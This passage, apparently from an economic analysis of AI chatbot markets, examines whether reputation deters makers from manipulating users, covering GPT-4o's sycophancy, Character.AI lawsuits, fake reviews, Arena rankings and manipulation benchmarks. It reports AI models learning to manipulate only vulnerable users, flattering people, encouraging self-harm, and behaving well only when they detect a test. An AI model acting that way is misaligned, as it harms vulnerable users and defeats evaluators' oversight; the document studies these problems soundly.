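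If a maker tests different replies on its users and counts only messages, it will keep all five tactics, because each of them increased the number of messages. If it also counts cancellations, it will probably drop the threats and the pleas but keep the hook. Customers' reactions would then make the product more polite without making it less manipulative.

These results are stated intentions about a fictional app, which people formed after reading two lines of dialogue. Someone attached to a companion might forgive a plea that a stranger finds repellent, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night might lose patience with it, particularly if the companion never has anything interesting to add. The neutral reply in Study 4 was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now") and may have put some people off, which would hide a small penalty for the hook. The message counts come from real conversations,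 but with a companion people had known for 15 minutes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in the market is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Users' reactions pushed OpenAI towards flattery at some times and away from it at others.

Users' ratings at first encouraged sycophancy in an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely than others. For an update in April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

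Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users in an A/B test. These users liked the new version. They were also more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because users had responded well.

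OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI therefore withdrew a flattering product within days of releasing it, as the optimistic view of reputation would predict. But this flattery was unusually easy to recognise, because it appeared almost overnight. Regular users could compare the new answers with those from a week earlier, and a single screenshot was enough to show the problem. Neither account mentions customers leaving in large numbers, so embarrassment may have influenced OpenAI more than lost revenue.

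The same update pleased the testers but annoyed the public. The testers' approval was an average over many private conversations, in which a user can mistake a compliment for a fair judgement. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, who saw the compliments on other people's bad ideas as well as on their own. Perhaps most users would have kept liking the update if nobody had mocked it.

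The public reaction also removed only part of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. The company kept the March version to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default until August, and in those months some users in fragile mental states came to serious harm. Once the most conspicuous flattery was gone, users did not protest the rest on a comparable scale.

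### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more. Users who wanted the old model back protested. Some described the loss as a bereavement, and others announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

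Market feedback now pushed towards the more flattering model and threatened revenue more directly than it had in April. But the protesters wanted different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o and found that about 27% expressed an attachment to the model, while 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around its answers, and they would have had reason to object to losing it without notice even if it had never flattered anybody. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found a similar mixture, including complaints about the replacement and about how OpenAI had made its decisions. People who post under a protest hashtag are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. Altman told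 reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI did put a safety measure ahead of what these customers wanted. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu recounts that this switching became a separate complaint.

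Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Here the fear of losing customers, which is supposed to keep a firm honest, gave OpenAI a reason to make a safer product more ingratiating.

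OpenAI responded in part by letting users choose a personality for the chatbot. After the April episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had observed that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and by the autumn they could pick one such as "candid" or "friendly". That should help users like the large minority in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues who preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, though most participants picked the one that agreed with them.

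In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered much of what people had missed, because the protests had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could also adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Some business customers kept GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

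The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users could not choose it. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT each day, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of users, but that was too few to save the model. Most usage had shifted to its successors, though the earlier protests still influenced how those successors behaved.

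Whether this amounts to a return of flattery depends on whether the protesters missed the model's warmth or its agreement. A warm assistant can still tell someone that their business plan is weak, and a maker that offered both warmth and candour might satisfy most of them. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the warmth of replies separately from their content gives some reason to doubt this. Agreement made people more willing to use the model again, but warmth alone had no significant effect. However, the participants had read only a single reply about an imaginary quarrel, and people who have talked to the same model for a year may care more about how it speaks to them.

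## Manipulation aimed at users who will not complain

When every user gets the same product, its maker has to consider how the least tolerant users will react. But a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so its maker can flatter or pressure the people who will put up with it and treat everybody else honestly.

### How informed users protect the rest

Economists have long argued that well-informed customers protect careless ones. A supermarket can't easily charge one price to shoppers who compare prices and another to those who don't, so if enough shoppers compare, everyone pays a reasonable price.

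If an assistant treats all its users alike, those who would notice manipulation can protect those who wouldn't. Suppose a tenth of users would recognise it within a month and leave for good, while the rest would never notice. With honest profit of $10 a month per user and a δ of 0.98, as in the base case, each departure costs the maker $490. Manipulating everyone then pays only if it adds more than about $1.09 a month per user to profit, or about $9.60 if half the users would recognise it. The protection is fairly weak because the maker loses the observant users only once and can then manipulate the others for as long as they stay.

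If the maker can tell which users would notice manipulation, those users no longer protect the rest. The maker can manipulate only the users who won't notice, so nobody leaves and even a gain of one cent a month is worth having. A chatbot can often tell the two groups apart from the conversation, since people mention their age and worries and show how much they trust it. Informed users can't warn the others either, because they never see the manipulation.

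### Why rivals do not educate naive customers

A competitor could try to win customers by explaining how the maker exploits them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this is often unprofitable. One of its examples is a printer whose buyers overlook the price of ink. Firms would gain nothing by hiding a price if every buyer assumed that a hidden price was probably high, but some buyers never think about the hidden price.

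Suppose that a printer costs $100 to make and half its buyers are naive. They later pay the maker $60 more for ink than the ink costs to produce. The other half buy their ink elsewhere, which is $5 worth of trouble for them. Competition pushes the price of the printer down to $70, so the maker loses $30 on each informed buyer and earns $30 on each naive one.

Now an honest firm offers a printer for $100, sells ink at cost and advertises what the other makers are doing. A naive buyer who understands the advertisement can pay the honest firm $100, or pay $70 for another maker's printer and spend $5 worth of effort avoiding the expensive ink. The second option is cheaper, so the advertisement brings the honest firm no customers. The other makers won't explain the trick either, since every customer they educated would turn from a $30 profit into a $30 loss. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse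 of debiasing". Informed buyers have little reason to complain, because naive buyers are paying for part of their printers. Sarver (2024) points out in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that competition may drive profits to zero without ending the exploitation.

A free assistant that earns commissions by steering its users is similar to the cheap printer. A user who learns about the steering can avoid it with a short request for a comparison table and keep using the free service. If a rival charging $10 a month for impartial advice publicised the steering, it would mainly teach people how to get impartial advice from the free assistant.

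The curse applies only where customers have an easy way to avoid the trap. Someone who realises that a companion app plays on their loneliness probably can't stop it with a one-line request, so an honest rival has a better chance of winning them over, if they want to leave.

### What targeting earns

Suppose a maker has one million users and 2% of them are vulnerable. In the base case, exposure drives away a fifth of all users. Those 200,000 customers are worth $490 each, so the maker loses $98 million.

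Suppose manipulation earns the maker an extra $30 a month from each vulnerable user but only $2 from each of the others. Assume the chance of exposure is 0.5% a month if the maker manipulates only vulnerable users, since few people could notice, and 30% a month if it manipulates everyone.

| | Vulnerable users only | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit per month | $600,000 | $2.56 million |
| Chance of exposure per month | 0.5% | 30% |
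| Expected cost of exposure | $490,000 | $29.4 million |
| Net result | $110,000 gain | $26.84 million loss |

Reputation therefore deters this maker from manipulating 98% of its users but does not protect the other 2%. With a 0.5% chance of detection each month, the maker can expect to go undetected for 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

Targeting is profitable only by a narrow margin. It becomes unprofitable if the risk of exposure rises above about 0.61% a month, or if more than about 24.5% of users would leave after exposure. The share who would leave is hard to estimate. Harm to vulnerable people may anger users more than a slanted laptop recommendation would, but most users would also learn from the news that the maker had treated them well.

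The size of the user base also matters, because the maker gains only from the victims but can lose other customers too if the scheme is exposed. Suppose each victim has the same small chance of exposing it. A maker with two million users has twice as many victims and earns twice as much from them, but it also runs about twice the risk of losing twice as many customers. Its expected cost rises to nearly $2 million a month, which exceeds the $1.2 million gain, so targeting no longer pays. On these assumptions, the largest makers have the most reason to leave vulnerable users alone, unless they can find victims who are even less likely to speak up.

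### A chatbot that learned to pick its targets

A maker can end up with this policy without intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on users' ratings can produce it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and ratings, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

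In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable, with background notes hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else.

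Out of 100 such users, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98, giving everyone encouragement pleases two, and giving each group what it prefers pleases all 100. Training for approval therefore leads to the same policy as the profit calculation above, even though nobody has done that calculation.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but behaved almost as badly. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation as a result.

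The experiment is two years old, it used a far weaker model than current ones, and its conversations contained scripted clues that a user was vulnerable. In later evidence from real products, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the ratings that Claude's users gave to distorting conversations suggest that real people sometimes reward harmful replies, as the simulation assumed. But the update flattered everyone, and the evidence that training can make a model single out vulnerable users still comes mainly from the simulation.

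A product can also harm just a few people when everyone gets the same version. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update did this. Informed users did little to protect those few, because healthy users have no reason to leave over flattering answers that don't affect them.

### Why these users stay quiet

Children have little experience to judge a chatbot's behaviour by. A child who suspects something is wrong may still keep quiet for fear that a parent will take the app away. Many children also use free accounts, so they have no subscription to cancel.

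A lonely adult may know that an AI companion is pressing them to stay, yet still be glad of its company. They also have fewer people to tell. This lowers both p and s in the deterrence condition, because the user neither tells others nor leaves.

Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to recognise the harm. If a chatbot agrees with their delusion, they see the agreement as good judgement. After recovering, they may blame their illness rather than the product, or feel too embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot to mention the harm.

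Some users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, strongly value a product that others accuse of harming them. When the company barred users under 18 from its chatbots, some teenagers grieved. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who "cried over it for days" and another who had turned to the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. Customers who feel like this are unlikely to punish the app's maker, though their distress doesn't show whether the app was good for them.

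### The Character.AI cases

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users create most of the characters. The Decoder's *character ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that most of the audience is Gen Z or younger. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, put average use at 80 minutes a day.

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders, Google and its parent Alphabet in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. Two parents sued in Texas on behalf of minors in December 2024, and the parents of a 13-year-old sued in Colorado in September 2025. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) sets out the court records. In a later filing, several states said the families' suits alleged that the chatbots had psychologically manipulated and isolated children, among other harms.

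The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product under liability law. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, without deciding whether they were true. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia's side formally ended the case on 15 October. Moen adds that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of late October 2026. So no court has established that Character.AI's product manipulated these children, or that the company singled out vulnerable users.

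In all three cases, a parent sued. A child with an attentive parent may therefore be a riskier target than a lonely adult nobody watches over.

Character.AI gradually added a separate model for minors, a parental monitoring tool, limits on romantic conversations and notices about time spent in the app. Dataconomy's *character ai is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports that use by under-18s fell noticeably after these measures. On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, one critic objected that the ban left the incentives behind the product's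 design unchanged and that adults are susceptible too.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued. A newly unredacted version of the complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves in conversations from 2025 (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added further safeguards. If the allegations are true, serious harm continued for months after Garcia's case made the danger public.

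### Whether a scandal about a few victims is expensive

A maker may have more to lose than the example above suggests. People who would not mind a biased recommendation can be outraged by harm to a child, and one well-documented death may damage a company more than thousands of minor grievances. Character.AI looks like a strong case for this view. Investors valued it at about a billion dollars in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

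Character.AI's accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without its legal costs. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a court declaration by the current chief executive, which states that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings list legal costs as a contributing cause but describe a business that was unsustainable even without them.

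These figures also suggest that losing customers was a weak threat to this company. The average user seems to have cost more in computing than they brought in, so m in the deterrence condition may have been zero or negative. Some of that spending may have gone on training models rather than serving users, and the company presumably hoped for larger profits later, but a user who left in disgust in 2025 may well have saved it money.

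The evidence on how many users left is poor. Clank's *Character.AI Review 2026* (2026) cites an outside estimate that monthly users fell from 28 million in mid-2024 to 20 million in January 2026. That 29% fall would be enough to deter targeting in the example if the scandal had caused all of it. But The Decoder had already reported 20 million before the ban on minors, while Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reported more than 28 million after the company had announced the ban. Users also had other reasons to leave. The founders and dozens of employees had gone back to Google in 2024, and the company later switched to cheaper technology.

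Some users left because of the safeguards rather than the harm that prompted them. Use by minors fell after the company introduced the safeguards, and Coinlive quotes Anand accepting that "some users will churn" because of the ban. The backlash in Coinlive's headline was about the message people saw when they tried to delete their accounts. Anyone who tried to leave could see that message, but only a few families had seen the conversations described in the lawsuits.

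The brand kept some value through all of this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced on 2 December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and its name. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of the technology. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s, which make up more than two million of about 21 million American accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states have objected to the handling of users' chats. The sale still needs approval from a court, which will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

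Families and public officials seem to have put more pressure on Character.AI than its customers did. Public anger probably encouraged those families and officials, so reputation may have acted as an indirect deterrent, but legal costs and regulation are a separate deterrent from lost business. The case may also have led other makers to expect more harm from a similar scandal.

The first lawsuit came 25 months after the app's public launch, compared with the 200 months a maker could expect in the example. A figure of 0.5% a month may therefore underestimate the risk when the harm is as grave as a child's death, though it may overestimate the risk when a lonely adult spends more than they can afford on an AI companion each month and tells nobody.

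## How one user's harm becomes public knowledge

When a user notices manipulation and leaves quietly, the maker loses one customer. The chance of wider exposure, p, also depends on whether the people who notice tell others and whether the others believe them.

### Why few people report

Suppose an assistant steers a woman to a poor laptop. A warning that takes her half an hour to write would save 500 strangers $20 each, or $10,000 in total. But she has already lost her money and gains nothing by writing it, so she may well not bother. Arbel calls the general problem "reputation failure". A review is a public good, meaning anyone can use it for free and no reader uses it up. People therefore write too few reviews, and information about a bad product spreads slowly.

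The reviews that do appear are unrepresentative. People are more likely to review a very good or very bad experience than a middling one, and some misstate what happened, for money or to make themselves look better. Arbel cites a comparison of user ratings with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The average correlation was 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative. Buyers may care about different things from professional testers, which could explain part of the gap. Shoppers still rely on reviews. In a survey Arbel cites, 82% of American adults said they read them at least sometimes before buying something new.

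Much manipulation by AI products leaves users with middling experiences, which people rarely write about. Hardly anyone would post a review because an assistant praised their essay too warmly or recommended the second-best dishwasher.

### Reviews that sellers buy

Sellers can also pay for praise. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) distinguishes two harms this causes on Amazon. Misinformation is the false impression that fake reviews give of a product, and mistrust is wary shoppers' marking down of every rating, including honest ones. For example, suppose five-star products deserve their rating if their reviews are honest but deserve only three stars if the seller bought the reviews. If a quarter of five-star products have bought reviews, and shoppers know this but can't tell which ones, they should treat five stars as 4.5. That is a star and a half more than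 the cheats deserve and half a star less than the honest sellers deserve.

The researchers found about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews in private Facebook groups. They tracked the ratings, prices, sales ranks and advertising of these products and their close competitors every week, and ran a paid survey asking shoppers how common they thought fake reviews were. They then built a demand model to simulate three markets they could not observe: one with no fake reviews, one with fake reviews that shoppers fully trusted, and one with no fake reviews but with shoppers as suspicious as they are today.

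UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* summarises a study which found that sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer and cut their prices. In an earlier version of the study, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) put the net loss to consumers at about 24 cents, or 1% of the median purchase price. Most of the harm to consumers came from misinformation. Mistrust also led them to buy the wrong things, but it made highly rated sellers compete harder on price, which offset most of the harm from mistrust.

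Those price cuts help shoppers but weaken the deterrent, because they shrink the premium an honest seller would lose by cheating. In the deterrence condition, m falls for every honest seller because the others cut their prices.

Shoppers in the survey knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were poor at spotting them, and reading the reviews did not help. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a weak sign of cheating, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is one of the better signs of a credible rating.

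Amazon has mixed reasons to remove fake reviews. The 2024 version of the paper concluded that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating them, but the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Removing them quietly, as Amazon does now, costs it the most in the short run, because the sellers who used them sell less and shoppers don't become more trusting.

Some theorists argue that bought reviews can inform buyers. In *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025) model firms that inflate their ratings at a cost. If buyers correctly allow for the inflation, they are better off, because firms with better products inflate more, and fiercer competition reduces the faking. If buyers take ratings at face value, fiercer competition can increase it. Evidence from Amazon is closer to the pessimistic case. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He,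 Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found that when sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that sellers had bought reviews mostly for low-quality products.

An assistant that reads reviews for its user can make the problem worse. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* found that Amazon's AI-written summaries gave too much prominence to fake reviews. After Amazon introduced the summaries, products more likely to have fake reviews rose about 20% in the sales rankings, while products sold by Amazon itself, which are harder to manipulate, fell about 10%.

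### Why chatbots are harder to review than kettles

Users can learn less from someone else's complaint about a chatbot than from a complaint about a kettle, because everyone who buys the same model of kettle gets the same product. A chatbot writes a different answer for each user, in private, and chooses its words partly at random, so someone who repeats another user's question may get a good answer. The maker can then call the bad answer a fluke, often correctly.

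Comparing many conversations can reveal a bias that no single one would show. Suppose an assistant should recommend a certain brand 20% of the time but recommends it 30% of the time because its maker is paid to promote it. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 recommendations to tell these rates apart reliably. A user who asks for one recommendation a week would need more than two and a half years, and the maker would probably have replaced the model several times by then. If 140 users pooled their answers, they could do it in a week, but none of them has much reason to organise this.

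Outsiders do see how many people use a product. Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina (2025), in *Endogenous Quality in Social Learning*, analyse markets in which purchases are public but buyers' experiences are not. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and is worth $50 if it is honest and nothing otherwise, so a newcomer should subscribe if it is at least 40% likely to be honest. Newcomers also form a first impression, which is right 70% of the time. Once other people's subscriptions have raised the estimated chance of honesty to 62%, a newcomer with a bad impression still puts it at 41% and subscribes. From then on everyone subscribes whatever their impression, so newcomers learn nothing about honesty from further subscriptions. In the model, the seller then stops spending on quality.

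Sellers invest more when buyers' experiences are public. For a chatbot, this would mean publishing conversations, which many users would rightly refuse. Screenshots are a partial substitute, but they are easy to fake and rarely include the earlier messages that may have prompted the answer.

### When one firm's misconduct taints the rest

In the economist Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group's past conduct. A member of a distrusted group has less to gain from behaving well, and newcomers can suffer for the misconduct of people who left long ago.

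AI companies may share a reputation in this way, since few users know much about how they differ. Suppose five equal firms share a market. Exposing one of them drives away as many users as in the base case, but all five firms lose users equally. The exposed firm loses 4% of its users instead of 20%, and the threshold falls from $4.90 to 98 cents. If the other four firms are already manipulating, the fifth also loses about 0.8% of its users every month to their scandals, even if it is honest. This makes its future business worth less, and the threshold falls to about 70 cents. A firm that could earn an extra 80 cents by manipulating would therefore stay honest if its rivals were honest, but would manipulate if they were already doing so.

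How much users blame the whole industry probably depends on the complaint. The uproar over flattery in April 2025 concerned one version of ChatGPT, and rivals could have gained from it. But a vague belief that chatbots tell people what they want to hear damages every maker, including one that has worked hard to prevent flattery.

### Leaderboards built on votes

A public ranking can collect the judgements that users would otherwise keep to themselves. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

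1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In a comparison published in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1492 on Arena and GPT-5.4 scored 1468. A 24-point lead corresponds to winning 53.4% of the votes, so an ingratiating manner that swung four votes in every hundred could close it. Arena measures what people prefer immediately after reading an answer. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a majority chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying it alongside the others, so such votes can easily reward flattery.

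Makers can also choose what they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high. Later votes would shrink a lead due to luck but confirm one gained by suiting voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

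Training on data from Arena helps too. In one of the study's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclose this. The study ended in April 2025, so Arena may have changed these practices since.

Arena's voters are unpaid, and much of its money comes from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. AI developers and other businesses buy it for detailed analysis based on users' feedback. Arena is in a similar position to the credit rating agencies in Akerlof's example. It has a reputation to protect, since nobody would pay for a ranking that the public ignored, but the agencies also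 had reputations to protect.

In October, Arena added an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ranking covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, but the list leaves out flattery and paid steering.

### Tests for manipulation

Researchers have built direct tests for manipulation. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to provoke "dark patterns", which are designs that push users into things they did not intend. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three other AI models judged the answers.

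| Behaviour | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% | 52–94% |
| Cultivating a false friendship with the user | 77% | 41–97% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 15–86% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1–76% |
| Favouring its maker's products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 1–32% |

The overall average was 48%, but the prompts invited these behaviours, so the figure doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Some of the behaviours need not benefit the developer, so not all of them count as manipulation in the sense used here. The comparison between companies is more useful. Models from the same developer had similar overall rates, and Anthropic's had the lowest. If that pattern persists, users can learn something about a company's next model from its last one, which a lasting reputation requires.

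All of those models are now old. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some much newer, in 1,000 four-turn conversations. The model under test received a hidden instruction stating its main objective. GPT-4o played the user and also scored each conversation for 15 kinds of manipulation on a scale from 0 to 10. Flattering feedback was among the most common kinds, whereas DarkBench had found sycophancy to be the rarest behaviour it measured. How manipulative a model appears evidently depends a good deal on the test.

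Four of the five models that had scored above 1420 on Arena were also the four most manipulative in the test. Voters had not marked them down for it, perhaps because an Arena vote rarely involves a hidden objective. More capable models may also be better at following hidden instructions. The exception, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as the judge. Favouritism might partly explain its lower manipulation score, since Kran and colleagues had noticed that a Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on one behaviour. However, Yue and colleagues did have people score a sample of the conversations.

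Changing the hidden instruction made one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, markedly more or less manipulative. A model can therefore test well and still be manipulative in some products built on it. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which is where a maker would put an order to push sponsored goods. Outsiders could test the finished product instead, but they would have to repeat the test whenever the maker changed the product.

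Philanthropic and academic money has paid for much of this work. Apart Research, a non-profit research group, sponsored the computing for DarkBench, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, also supported it. Huawei employees worked on CogManip, which did not test any of Huawei's own AI models. Grants keep testers independent of the companies they test, but they seldom pay for repeating the tests every few months.

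A maker can train its model to pass a published test. Kran and colleagues even recommend using their prompts to train dark patterns out of models. This may well improve a model's behaviour, but a good score on the same prompts is then weak evidence of how the model treats users elsewhere.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. Arena gave this as a reason for its new ranking, arguing that a fixed test stops working once models can detect it. Suppose a model manipulates users in 40% of conversations of a certain kind, but detects nine out of ten test conversations and behaves well in those. Its measured rate would be 4%. Training that rewards good results on detectable tests could produce this gap without anyone intending it. Secret, frequently changed questions make tests harder to detect, but then the public has to trust the tester, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns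 that private evaluators carry their own risks.

Tests may not need to cover every manipulative tactic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including several kinds of manipulation, and found a general factor, meaning that models that behaved well in some respects tended to behave well in others. A user who reads that a model lies about finishing its work therefore has some reason to distrust its shopping advice too.

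### Makers' reports and the press

Makers know far more than any outside tester, because they hold the conversations. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million chats with Claude could measure things that invented prompts can't. But a maker pays for its own safety report, chooses the tests and decides what to publish. It can leave out an embarrassing measure without anyone noticing, because readers don't expect any particular one. The blogger fargento complains in *The missing column* that alignment results are hard to compare between companies and that no standard figure exists for the leading models. If one did, readers would be suspicious of a maker that left it out.

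Journalists can reach people that testers can't, such as former employees and bereaved families. The *New York Times* investigation of GPT-4o relied on employees to establish what OpenAI's own tests had shown before the release. Reporters also bring technical findings to a wider public. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported a British government institute's finding that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions online. Readers and advertisers pay for this work, but an investigation, like a review, is a public good. It may take months, and rival outlets can repeat its main findings within hours. Companies can also influence coverage by granting interviews to some reporters and refusing others.

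The press, like reviewers, favours extreme cases. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and a reporter could describe each one as a distinct event. A companion app that delays every goodbye by a minute produces no such event, even if it delays millions of people every night.

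## Whether users who know can leave

A maker loses business from exposure only if users who hear about it leave. In the deterrence condition, s is the share of these users who leave. The base case put s at a fifth, with no explanation of why the other four fifths would stay with a product they know to be manipulative. Many may have good reason to stay, since switching takes effort and rivals may be no better.

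### When leaving is worth the trouble

Suppose an assistant's slanted recommendations cost a user $2 a month, and she values a dollar next month at 98 cents today. If she stays, her losses from now on are worth 2/(1 − 0.98), or $100. She should move to an honest rival only if that would cost her less than $100 in money, time and annoyance. A maker could therefore take $2 a month from a user whose moving costs are a little over $100, even if she knew exactly what it was doing.

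Her decision also depends on what she expects from the rival. If she thinks it would cost her $1.50 a month in the same way, moving saves her only 50 cents a month, which is worth $25. If she expects the rival to be just as bad, she stays even if moving is free.

To work out s, suppose users' moving costs are spread evenly between zero and $500. A loss of $2 a month then drives away the fifth of users whose costs are below $100, as in the base case. If users expect the rival to take $1.50 a month, only 5% leave, and the largest g that reputation deters falls from $4.90 to about $1.23. So reputation deters less manipulation when many users believe that all chatbots manipulate people.

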